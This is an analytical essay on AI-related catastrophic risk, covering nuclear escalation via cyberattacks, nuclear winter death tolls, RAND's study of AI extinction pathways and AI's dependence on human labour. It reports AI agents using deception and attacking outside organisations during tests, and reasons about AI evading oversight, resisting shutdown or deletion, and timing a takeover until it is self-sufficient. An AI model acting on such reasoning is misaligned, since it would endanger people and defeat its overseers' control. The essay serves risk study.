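These arguments are mostly about a healthy society hit by a single catastrophe. On Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, years of smaller AI-caused harms might already have weakened society before then. In her fictional scenario, a grid attack in 2040 leads to collapse, but a society that still trusted its government and its news might have recovered from the same attack after a short period of hardship.

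She uses systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, to explain how this could happen. A disturbance spreads through the links between economic, political and military systems, and feedback amplifies it. In one of her examples, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with still more surveillance. At some threshold, a small further push suddenly changes the whole system. People may partly recover between shocks, but the system generally becomes more fragile over time.

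Climate change works somewhat like this, since no single emission does much harm but the total may be impossible to reverse. The comparison shows that gradual damage can be permanent, but not that social damage is. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, whereas public trust has collapsed and recovered many times.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, develops a related account and describes the two as complementary. A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. His model makes three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, the harms will interact so that the total is much greater than the sum of its parts, and the result will be bad enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. If H stands for the amount of harm, the second claim says that for harms A and B

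H(A and B together) ≫ H(A alone) + H(B alone)

where ≫ means "is much greater than". Cyberattacks and unemployment, for example, would have to be much worse together than their separate effects would suggest.

He explains the interaction mainly through society's capacity to respond. Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens the state. One emergency could use up the people and money needed for the next, as COVID-19 did in British hospitals in 2020, when they postponed planned operations. The rich could buy protection and so have less reason to fix anything, and disinformation could stop people agreeing on what the problem is. This is more specific than Kasirzadeh's account of networks, and there is good evidence for parts of it.

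But Bales deliberately looks at how things could go wrong. He leaves aside cases where AI strengthens cyber defence more than attack, and mentions only in passing that a dramatic accident might lead to regulation that prevents other harms. This is a reasonable way to find a threat worth studying, but not to estimate how likely the threat is, because the interactions that would reduce the harm may be just as strong. He claims only that the model is plausible enough to deserve further study.

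The two accounts differ most in how they end. In Kasirzadeh's, society collapses, and she has to explain why it doesn't recover. Bales describes three main routes, none of which ends in collapse. In one, a few people, companies or states gain extreme power and use AI surveillance and automated armies to keep it. In another, people hand over so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody steers society any more. In the third, a weakened society becomes an easier target for AI systems that seek power. Bales mentions collapse only in passing, remarking that lost capacity could leave humanity more exposed to pandemics or nuclear war.

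It is easier to argue that his endings would be permanent, since rulers with that much power could use it to prevent change. But he calls the catastrophe existential only if the concentration of power lasts. Past dictatorships have ended when rulers died, armies defected or rivals invaded, and he would need to show that AI would prevent each of these. The infrastructure attack plays only a minor part here, as one of several pressures on a government. The permanent loss comes from whoever or whatever takes advantage of those pressures.

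### Telling collapse from repair

Societies that survive a long series of crises can look similar whether they are slowly failing or coping well, so the number of crises survived is poor evidence of which is happening. A society declines if people repair less than they lose. Suppose it begins with 100 points of capacity, loses 10 in each crisis, and restores 8 before the next. After 25 crises, it is down to 50. If people learn enough from the early crises to cut the loss to 8, the decline stops, and the society can continue indefinitely.

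The accumulative hypothesis therefore predicts that recovery from shocks of a similar size will take longer and be less complete each time. Ecologists have found that some lakes and other natural systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. Researchers could look for the same pattern in how long it takes utilities to restore power, hospitals to clear their backlogs, or voters to regain trust in an election authority. Kasirzadeh calls for simulations, monitoring and a search for early warning signs, but she doesn't say where the critical threshold lies. For now, a supporter of the hypothesis could therefore explain any number of successful recoveries by saying that society had not reached the threshold yet.

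The evidence from Ukraine and Puerto Rico is mixed. Russia has bombed Ukraine's power system repeatedly since October 2022, and crews have kept restoring supply, though with less generating capacity, long periods of rationing and a lot of equipment from abroad. Puerto Rico's grid never became reliable after Hurricane Maria, and the whole island lost power again on 31 December 2024 and in April 2025. Repair has been incomplete in both places, as Kasirzadeh would expect, but neither has suffered a general collapse. Both had outside help, which would be missing if every country were in trouble at once.

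Even a clear slowdown in recovery would be evidence that a collapse was coming, not that it would be permanent. Evidence of permanence would require an obstacle that kept hindering survivors after the collapse, such as depleted fuel or a regime that nobody could remove. If a region with fertile land, peace and plenty of surviving engineers still failed to rebuild for generations, that would be strong evidence of a further obstacle. If isolated regions began restoring local power and trade within a few years without outside help, the case for a permanent collapse would be much weaker. There are many historical examples of recovery from regional disasters, but the whole industrial world has never collapsed, so there are none of recovery on that scale.

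## Could a cyberattack lead to nuclear war or another threat that kills everyone?

A cyberattack could help start a nuclear war, most plausibly by damaging the systems a nuclear power uses to detect attacks and command its forces. The war might kill billions of people, including many who had never depended on a power grid, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation reached the same conclusion about nuclear weapons when they studied how AI could cause extinction. They could not rule out extinction from pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet, though either would take far more than a cyberattack.

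### How governments could misread an attack

Nuclear powers depend on satellites, radars and communications links to warn them of an attack and carry orders to their forces. Many of these systems also serve conventional forces. The American satellites that would detect a nuclear launch also detect launches of conventional missiles, so an enemy in a conventional war might want to disable them even if it had no intention of using nuclear weapons. The physicist James Acton calls this overlap entanglement. *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019) examines how attacks on shared systems in a conventional war would also weaken the victim's command of its nuclear forces.

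Researchers worried about unintended escalation to nuclear war before cyberattacks mattered much. The Atlantic Council (2021) counts Barry Posen's 1991 book *Inadvertent Escalation* among the most important works on the subject. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) includes cyber weapons among the newer causes of entanglement, along with anti-satellite weapons, missile defences and precise conventional weapons.

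Suppose the United States and China were at war over Taiwan, and Chinese hackers disabled part of the American early-warning network to help conventional missiles get through. Officials in Washington might conclude that China was about to launch nuclear weapons and wanted to hide it. Acton (2018) calls this "misinterpreted warning" in *Escalation Through Entanglement*.

Washington might also feel pressure to escalate even if it judged China's intentions correctly. If it expected a nuclear war later, it would want to limit the damage by destroying some Chinese weapons on the ground and intercepting others, and it would need its sensors for both. As it lost those sensors, it might decide to act while it still could. Acton calls this the "damage-limitation window". *Escalation through Entanglement* also covers crisis instability, the older idea that a state has a reason to use its nuclear weapons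 early if it fears losing them to a first strike.

Cyber intrusions make such mistakes easier because spying and preparing an attack can look the same. In a 2020 article on cyber warfare, Acton pointed out that a state that finds foreign software in its nuclear command system may not be able to tell quickly what it is for. A spy who only wanted to know whether an attack was coming could therefore make the other state believe it was about to be attacked.

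The victim may also blame the wrong state. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. Twenty years later, Russian hackers attacked the Winter Olympics' computers and left clues that pointed to North Korea.

AI agents could also carry out an attack that no government or criminal ordered. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents were probably responsible. If agents in one country broke into a rival's warning network during a crisis, that country's government might have to explain an attack it did not yet know about, and the rival would have little reason to believe the explanation.

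### How people have handled false warnings

Two false alarms during the Cold War provide some encouraging evidence. In November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed them data from a training exercise. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. Officers doubted both warnings, and neither country launched anything. But the two countries were not fighting each other at the time, and the Americans could check their computers against working radars and satellites. A cyberattack might prevent such a check.

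The wargame study *Hacking Nuclear Stability* gives a more direct test. Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues had 580 players manage a crisis, and varied whether each side could hack the other's nuclear command system or had a weakness in its own. Players who learned that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players with a cyber weapon, who trusted it too much and attacked the enemy's nuclear forces more aggressively. Vulnerable players also tended to give subordinates advance authority to launch, or to automate the response, which raises the risk of an accident.

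Players in a game don't face real deaths, so their restraint is weak evidence of what a president would do. But the result does suggest that AI could make things worse if it found many flaws in an enemy's command system, which might persuade leaders that they could disarm the enemy safely. They could be wrong even if the flaws were real, because an attack that worked in testing might fail against one submarine or missile base, and that could be enough for the enemy to retaliate.

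### What the nuclear powers threaten

American and Russian policies both allow a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed one after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilian infrastructure and on nuclear command or warning systems. The 2022 review was less specific, calling deterrence of nuclear attack the fundamental role of nuclear weapons but keeping a role for them against a narrow range of other attacks with very grave consequences.

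Under the policy that President Putin signed in November 2024, Russia may consider using nuclear weapons if an enemy interferes with critical state or military facilities in a way that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response. That wording is broad enough to include cyberattacks, though it doesn't name them. Russia may also consider using nuclear weapons in response to conventional aggression that critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.

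The vagueness is deliberate, because an enemy that knew the precise threshold would know how much it could get away with. But the vagueness also makes the threshold easier to cross by accident. An attacker might consider a power station a civilian target, while the victim knows it supplies a command bunker.

An ordinary blackout would probably not start a nuclear war. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine's grid brought no military response from a nuclear power, and after NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage in NATO countries, the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges. These attacks were small compared with a week-long blackout for 100 million people, so they don't show how governments would respond to one. But they suggest that governments consider who attacked and why before treating a cyberattack as an act of war. The risk of nuclear war is highest when an attack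 affects nuclear command during a war or severe crisis.

### Sabotage as a way to control AI

Some strategists want states to threaten one another with sabotage to restrain the race to build powerful AI. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If one state came close to building an AI system that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would disable the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. Each state would expect this, so none would try to gain a monopoly on such AI.

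The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a similar condition is already emerging among AI powers, but that it could break down without careful management. They recommend agreeing in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them.

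The objection to MAIM is that it adds a new way to start the war it is supposed to prevent. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. To stop an AI project, a state must strike before the project succeeds, relying on its spies' estimate of what the developers are about to achieve, which could easily be wrong. If its cyberattack failed, it would have to choose between giving up and bombing the territory of a nuclear power. A strike on a data centre meant to delay a model might also look like an attack on the military, because the American armed forces buy computing from some of the companies that train advanced AI.

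This doesn't settle whether MAIM is a bad idea, because without it, a government that believed a rival was about to gain permanent dominance might still go to war, with no agreed steps to slow the escalation. The recommended safeguards would help most with misunderstandings about what an attacker wants, and less with misjudgments about how close a rival is to success, since even the developers may not know what their next model will be able to do.

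### How many people a nuclear war would kill

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war might come from hunger. Burning cities would send up soot, and if enough reached the upper atmosphere, it would block sunlight and cool the planet for years. Scientists call the most severe form of this cooling nuclear winter. The resulting famine could kill people in countries that took no part in the war and still had electricity.

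The most widely cited estimate comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They used a climate model to work out how six amounts of soot would change the weather and so affect major crops, livestock and ocean fisheries, then calculated how many people each country could feed. One teragram (Tg) is a million tonnes, and a kiloton is the explosive force of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.

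| Soot | Weapons used | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

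The first five rows represent wars between India and Pakistan, and the last a war between Russia and the United States with its allies.

The calculation assumes that international trade stops completely, which raises the death toll because a country with spare food cannot sell it to a hungry neighbour. It also assumes perfect rationing within each country. As CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* explains, the survivors get just enough food to live on, a little under 2,000 calories a day, and everyone else gets nothing. No real government could do that, and sharing the food more evenly would keep fewer people alive, so this assumption lowers the death toll. Xia and colleagues also found that measures such as wasting less food would help only a little.

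Xia and colleagues used the world population of 2010, about 6.7 billion. In the worst case, famine and the weapons together kill 5.7 billion people, or 85 percent, leaving about a billion alive. Some places do much better than others. Australia could still grow enough wheat in the model, although Xia and colleagues expected refugees to head there. The count stops after two years, but the cold would last longer. More people would die later, although there would also be far fewer to feed.

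### The dispute over smoke

These estimates start with soot already in the upper atmosphere, and the main scientific dispute is about how much would get there. Soot can stay for years in the stratosphere, above the clouds, while rain soon removes it lower down. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), most studies find that a large amount of soot at that height would cool the planet substantially, but they differ on whether city fires could lift it that far.

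*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares two groups' studies of such a war, which reached opposite conclusions. Mills and colleagues, from universities and a civilian research centre, found severe global cooling. Reisner and colleagues, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, found much smaller effects on the climate. The groups assumed different amounts of soot and different kinds of fire. In a firestorm, many fires merge and draw in air from all sides, and a powerful column of hot air lifts the smoke much more than ordinary fires that spread with the wind would.

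Alan Robock, a leading researcher on nuclear winter, and his colleagues criticised the Los Alamos work for having too little fuel on the ground, too much wind, no heat from condensing water vapour, and too short a simulation. In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the Los Alamos researchers ran more simulations with different amounts of fuel and argued that the simulated winds were gentle enough for a firestorm. They accepted that the heat from condensation needed more work.

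That concession matters because in 2022 Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps found that firestorm smoke needs the heat from condensing water to reach the stratosphere, and that simulations that leave out this heat are unsuitable for studying how high the smoke rises. Their finding counts against the Los Alamos result if firestorms form. But the same moisture can also wash soot out of the air, and nobody knows how much.

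The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) treats this washing-out as a major unknown. The committee, which reviewed the science at Congress's request, found that some of the greatest uncertainty is about the fires themselves. Modern cities contain different materials from the wooden cities that burned in the Second World War, and researchers don't understand well how rubble burns. The committee did no modelling, left out radioactive fallout, and did not estimate the effects of any particular war.

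The committee did suggest more realistic wars for others to model, the largest with 2,000 warheads. Earlier studies sometimes assumed that countries would fire their entire arsenals, but the committee thought they were more likely to fire about half, so the scenario with 4,400 weapons looks pessimistic. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied the question for the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated that a war between the United States and Russia would produce about 30 Tg of soot. In the table, that amount would leave between 1.4 and 2.1 billion people without food.

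Halving the soot would cut the harm by less than half, though, because once smoke has blocked most of the sunlight, more smoke makes less difference. The 47 Tg scenario has less than a third of the soot of the worst scenario but almost half as many hunger deaths.

Ross thinks institutions explain much of the disagreement. Scientists at weapons laboratories have tended to play down nuclear winter since the 1980s, when the astronomer Carl Sagan argued that the cooling would endanger even a country that won a nuclear war. If he was right, planning for a first strike would make little sense, and the laboratories benefit from spending on such plans. Ross clearly sympathises with the university scientists, some of whom have political aims of their own. Motives may explain which uncertainties each group emphasises, but knowing them doesn't help us estimate how much soot a burning city would produce.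 A United Nations panel expects to publish its own study in 2027.

The dispute matters much more for how many people would die than for whether anyone would survive. A nuclear war might kill hundreds of millions of people, mostly directly, if Los Alamos is right, or more than 5 billion if Xia and colleagues are right. Neither toll is close to the death rate above 99.9999 percent that extinction would require.

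Other effects of a nuclear war would kill more people but would not close that gap. Soot, for instance, would damage the ozone layer and let through more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that a war producing 5 Tg of soot would cause up to 75,000 extra deaths over the following century.

The academic review *Extinction of the human species* likewise considers it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly. It puts the world total at about 12,500 warheads, down from more than 70,000 in the 1980s. RAND (2024) reached a similar conclusion in an assessment of six global threats for the US Department of Homeland Security.

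Nuclear war could still lead to an existential catastrophe indirectly. In a discussion of the essay *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, one commenter agrees that nuclear war isn't a direct extinction risk but worries that afterwards governments might stop cooperating, liberal democracy might not return, and someone might release biological weapons when nobody could organise a defence. These fears are reasonable, but nobody has a good way to estimate the probabilities.

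### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They were sceptical when they began. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, in Scientific American, describes how Vermeer's team tested whether AI could cause extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They tried to disprove it by examining how an AI might use three dangers that people already consider existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

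RAND considered three ways AI could bring about nuclear war, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. A government might give AI a part in its launch decisions. AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, using propaganda about an enemy or false technical data. Or it might gain unauthorised control of the weapons. Deception needs the least access, since the AI would not have to control any missiles. False data could also have the same effect as an entangled cyberattack. Governments have done a little about the first danger. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

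The RAND researchers nevertheless found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, even if it started a war and fired every warhead in the world. There would be too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all the farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

Vermeer and his colleagues found pathogens harder to dismiss. They could not determine whether pathogens presented a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. The main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves once they saw what was happening. An AI would then have to reach them when the people and machines it relied on might already be gone. Vermeer sounds a little more worried in his article than in the report, calling a pandemic a "plausible extinction threat".

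Their third case was malicious geoengineering, or changing the climate to do harm. They thought ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, even if AI sped it up, because people could move towards the poles. But someone could make the whole planet uninhabitable by secretly releasing enough of certain much more powerful greenhouse gases. The researchers called this a "true extinction threat" and a possible counterexample to their hypothesis. They were unsure what AI would add, since people might be able to do it without AI.

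A combination of methods might also kill everyone when one alone would not, because the second attack would have fewer people left to kill. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. The study describes these as possibilities and doesn't estimate their probability.

Vermeer and his colleagues could not confirm their hypothesis in two of the three cases. They judged that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible, and that it would not happen by accident in any of the three. Vermeer thinks the danger is too uncertain to justify stopping AI development when people want its benefits. He would rather reduce nuclear weapons, limit the dangerous gases, improve pandemic monitoring and do more research on AI safety. His recommendation depends on how much AI's benefits are worth, which the study did not set out to measure.

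### Four things an AI would need

From the three cases, the RAND researchers drew four requirements:

1. The AI would have to aim at extinction.
2. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it and hiding what it was doing.
4. It would have to keep running without people to maintain it.

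Vermeer says that an AI without all four would fail. He thinks someone could plausibly build one that had them, perhaps without meaning to.

The cyberattacks of 2026 mostly provide partial evidence for the second requirement. An agent has reached the controls of a small simulated plant with no defenders, but it has not shown that it could run a real one for months against the staff's wishes. The agents that attacked outside organisations during tests were trying to do well in the tests, so their attacks are not evidence for the first requirement. Their use of deception is some evidence for the third, but deceiving an organisation for a few days is much easier than recruiting people into a worldwide plot and keeping it secret.

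Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that AI systems at the time could not cause a loss of human control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. That list overlaps with RAND's but leaves out surviving without people, because it covers loss of control, not extinction.

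Human defenders could make the second and third requirements harder to meet. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise on a "robot insurgency", in which participants had to respond to AI that controlled physical systems. They wanted infrastructure that could withstand attack, teams that could quickly analyse what the AI was doing, and a response plan, all in place before a crisis began. The exercise can't show whether these measures would work.

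The fourth requirement, that the AI can survive without people, doesn't apply equally to all three cases. With a pathogen, the AI would have to be there at the end to find the last survivors. With geoengineering, the gases would stay in the air for centuries and keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped running. The Sociable lists only three minimum capabilities for that case, and leaves this one out. Vermeer would answer that further action is necessary even after society begins to collapse. That is plausible, since the survivors would have years to fight the heating and the AI would have to stop them. But his rule that an AI without all four capabilities must fail is less certain for geoengineering, because dependence on people might not deter an AI that wanted everyone dead and did not care about its own survival.

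### Could an AI find another way?

The Existential Risk Observatory, which works on threats to humanity's survival, objected to the study within weeks. In *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, it argues that the researchers gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known dangers, and that they had tried to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. It also argues that an AI could take control first and kill people later.

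The objection about means is correct that three cases cannot prove that no extinction scenario exists. One good scenario would refute that claim, but to establish it the researchers would have to rule out every possible scenario, including ones nobody has thought of. Even if all three cases had turned out to be impossible, a fourth might have been possible. The objection therefore weakens the general conclusion that extinction would be very hard for AI to cause, but not the findings about nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering.

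It also casts some doubt on the first requirement. Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that AI would have to intend extinction because none of their three scenarios could happen by accident, but other scenarios might. For example, if AI systems ran a huge industrial economy that people could no longer stop, they might make the planet uninhabitable as a side effect, as people have wiped out animals they had nothing against.

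But the objection gives no evidence that an easier method exists. A commenter on the Observatory's article asked for a concrete example and noted that a rogue AI would still have only a limited set of tools. Supporters could reply that it's unfair to demand an example, since a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can be confident of losing without being able to name the winning moves. That is a reasonable point, but chess is known to be winnable, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that an easy way to kill everyone exists. Any method would need energy and materials, and it would have to reach people on remote islands as well as in cities.

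Someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people should therefore be less reassured by the RAND study than someone who expects modest progress, though neither can get a probability from it.

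## What human work do AI systems depend on, and does that protect people?

AI systems depend on millions of people who run power stations, repair equipment, make chips and transport supplies. If they all stopped work at once, most data centres would probably lose power within days, years before running short of working chips. An AI whose goals required it to keep running would therefore have a good reason not to kill everyone yet. But this dependence doesn't protect people from human attackers who want mass death, or from an AI whose goals don't require it to keep running afterwards.

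### The people behind a data centre

An AI data centre holds thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing for AI. Technicians replace failed parts and maintain the pumps and fans that carry heat away. Without cooling, the machines would overheat and shut down within minutes.

AI systems usually get their electricity from a grid that people monitor at all hours. In spring 2020, 37 employees of NYISO, the company that runs New York State's grid, lived at its two control centres for eight weeks to keep COVID-19 from spreading among them, according to its *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026). The operators would have been hard to replace. Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* reports that they need months of training on software that updates tens of thousands of data points every six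 seconds. Only 31 of the 37 were grid operators, so a small group can direct a whole state's supply. But the equipment they direct needs far more people, including power station crews, line workers, pipeline staff, and the miners and drivers who supply fuel.

Cotra's essay on self-sufficient AI lists steps that AI systems might have to carry out with robots if no people were left to make chips. They would mine very pure quartz, make silicon wafers from it, and turn the wafers into chips with lithography machines, which print circuits using light. Chip factories also need a steady supply of chemicals and spare parts, and ships and lorries to deliver them.

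Much of the knowledge involved is not written down. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan each know how to keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that AI systems could learn this from training or by trial and error.

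Nobody has counted the people in the whole chain. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions. Lee is unsure whether the number is in the millions or the hundreds of millions, but thinks it must be large because the work is so spread out. If a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines there can't.

As long as an AI needs the crew at its power station, it also needs the farmers and nurses who keep that crew fed and healthy. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has up to about 45 million vital workers, including 11 million farm workers and 17 million health workers. The estimate covers the minimum workforce needed for society's basic functioning, and counts only people who probably can't work from home.

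### What would stop first

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a question-and-answer column by Una, gives one of the few detailed estimates of how long power stations would run unattended, based on months of work in power station control rooms. Coal plants typically need an operator to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours, and many would shut down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants need less attention, but most pipelines would lose pressure in one to three days. A nuclear plant might run for up to a week, and a hydroelectric dam for days or weeks.

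The grid would fail sooner than its most reliable power stations, because each shutdown disturbs the rest. Una expects most of the United States and Canada to be without power within 24 hours. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 power plants shut down within hours, even though operators were trying to save them. A section of the grid in western New York kept running and later helped restart the rest, but only because people had isolated it.

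The estimate is informal and old. Coal supplied about 51 percent of American electricity when Una wrote, and now supplies less than a fifth. Solar panels and batteries might keep the power on in some small areas, although many are set up to disconnect when the grid fails. In another thought experiment about zombies, published by National Geographic, fossil fuel plants also shut down within 24 hours without a continuous supply of fuel. No one has tested any of this, so "within days" is a safer estimate than "within 24 hours".

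Data centres have batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that can often run for a day or several, after which someone has to deliver more fuel. Putting these estimates together gives a rough order:

| Time after all human work ends | What would probably stop |
|---|---|
| Hours | Chip production, mining and deliveries; many coal plants |
| One to three days | Most of the grid; gas pipelines |
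| Several days | Data centres on backup generators |
| Weeks | Most dams and other power stations still running |
| Months | Isolated data centres with their own power, as pumps and electrical equipment break |
| Years | Half of the chips, if they still had power |

The power could last much longer with warning. Una considers a gradual collapse in which staff cut off parts of the grid to save fuel for the rest. Coal plants have about 45 to 60 days' supply and could stretch it to six months or more, while nuclear plants might run for a year or more before refuelling. This scenario still relies on skilled people, but it suggests that an AI that prepared for the loss of human labour would have more time before the power failed than one that caused the loss without preparing.

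### How long the chips would last

Suppose a share f of a data centre's chips fails each year and nobody replaces them. The share still working after t years is

(1 − f)^t

Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. A breakdown by Lockwood attributes 148 of the interruptions to faulty GPUs and 72 to GPU memory. Those 220 failures amount to about 1,490 a year, or 9 percent of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives the same annual rate. With f at 9 percent, 62 percent of the chips would still work after five years, and half would have failed after a little more than seven.

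But an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, calls them "fatal" if the hardware must be reset, repaired or replaced, and distinguishes them from failures after which the same hardware can carry on. It cites a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting the training software fixed 73 percent of failures. An AI could do that without robots. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running 128 old GPUs, during which only 8 of 58 incidents required a new part. One of those parts was a GPU.

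Other reported failure rates are higher. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month, and the supplier had to repair many of the failures. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* counts all 419 of Meta's interruptions, including software bugs, and gets one failure per 50,000 hours of GPU operation.

The longest record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer. About 22 percent of the 19,319 Titan GPUs analysed in *SSH-Net* (2026) had one of two serious types of failure. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023) gives Titan's operating life as nearly seven years, so the annual failure rate was roughly 3.5 percent.

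| Hardware | Loss per year | Left after five years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's AI computers, 5% a month | 46% | 5% | 1.1 years |
| IBM's AI computers, 2% a month | 22% | 30% | 2.9 years |
| Meta, if every interruption destroyed a GPU | 17% | 39% | 3.7 years |
| Meta, GPU and memory failures only | 9% | 62% | 7.3 years |
| 128 old GPUs, all failed parts | 6% | 72% | 11 years |
| Titan | 3.5% | 84% | About 20 years |

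The rows measure slightly different things, and most probably overstate the permanent loss of chips. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traces a popular claim that GPUs last at most three years to an anonymous source, and points out that more than 95 percent of Titan's best-cooled GPUs survived that long.

The formula also assumes that old chips fail no faster than new ones, which makes it unreliable over long periods. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 855 servers in a container on the seabed off Orkney for two years. Only eight failed, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data*. At that rate, the formula implausibly predicts that half would still be working after nearly 150 years.

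Still, at any of these rates, electricity would be the more urgent problem. If 9 percent of chips failed each year, a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would lose about 26 on the first day, and software could move their work to others. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that already does something like this, although engineers still spent hours or days tracing faults that silently corrupted the results. A power failure would stop all 100,000 GPUs at once. Most power stations also need a continuous supply of fuel, whereas a finished chip needs nothing more from its factory.

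### The argument from dependence

An AI that killed everyone while it still relied on human labour would therefore soon lose its power supply. The research group AI Impacts concludes that murdering all humans "is suicide for the TAI" (transformative AI), and *The AI Apocalypse Myth* likewise calls it mass suicide. Cotra agrees that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. The same reasoning applies to wrecking the infrastructure an AI depends on. An AI that understood this and wanted to keep running would have a reason to wait until it no longer needed people.

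AI's dependence on human work is a good argument that people are safe for now, but it only gives an AI a reason to delay killing them. A reply to *The AI Apocalypse Myth* accepts that killing everyone today would probably be suicidal for the AI, but expects AI-controlled machines to eventually maintain the mines, factories and power stations. Even an AI with no resentment toward people would have a reason to speed up this change if it saw its dependence on them as a weakness.

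AI systems' dependence on human work would also not protect everyone while it lasted. If they needed 50 million workers, they would need about 0.6 percent of humanity. Those workers rely on many others for food, medicine and training, so the total number of people needed would be higher, but it might still be far below 8 billion. Cotra thinks the danger changes once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, because an AI could then rely on a small group of people who had joined it willingly or under threat.

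An AI that cared only about becoming self-sufficient should wait only if waiting gave it a better chance of that than attacking now. Today an attack would have almost no chance of making it self-sufficient, so even a small chance of getting there later favours waiting. But if people were about to delete the AI and replace it with a model that had different goals, waiting would leave it almost no chance either. It might then try a plan that would almost certainly fail, because it would have little to lose.

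### What the AI would have to want and know

The argument assumes that the AI wants to keep running. The standard reason to expect this is that a system can't pursue most goals after someone switches it off. That reason would apply to an AI that wanted to run a factory for a thousand years, but not to one whose goal was complete once the harm was done, such as an AI whose only goal was everyone's death. Losing power would not deter such an AI if the harm continued without it, as harm from the greenhouse gases in RAND's study would.

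It is also unclear what continuation means for current AI agents, many of which stop when their task ends. An agent that expects to stop in an hour might give no weight to whether the grid works next month.

The AI also has to understand its dependence. Current models can explain that data centres need electricity, but predicting whether a particular attack would spread to their own power supply is harder. People make this kind of mistake too. The Russian hackers who made NotPetya had good reason to spare their own country, but it still damaged Russian companies. An AI that meant to disable only one rival's data centre could similarly damage a grid it needed.

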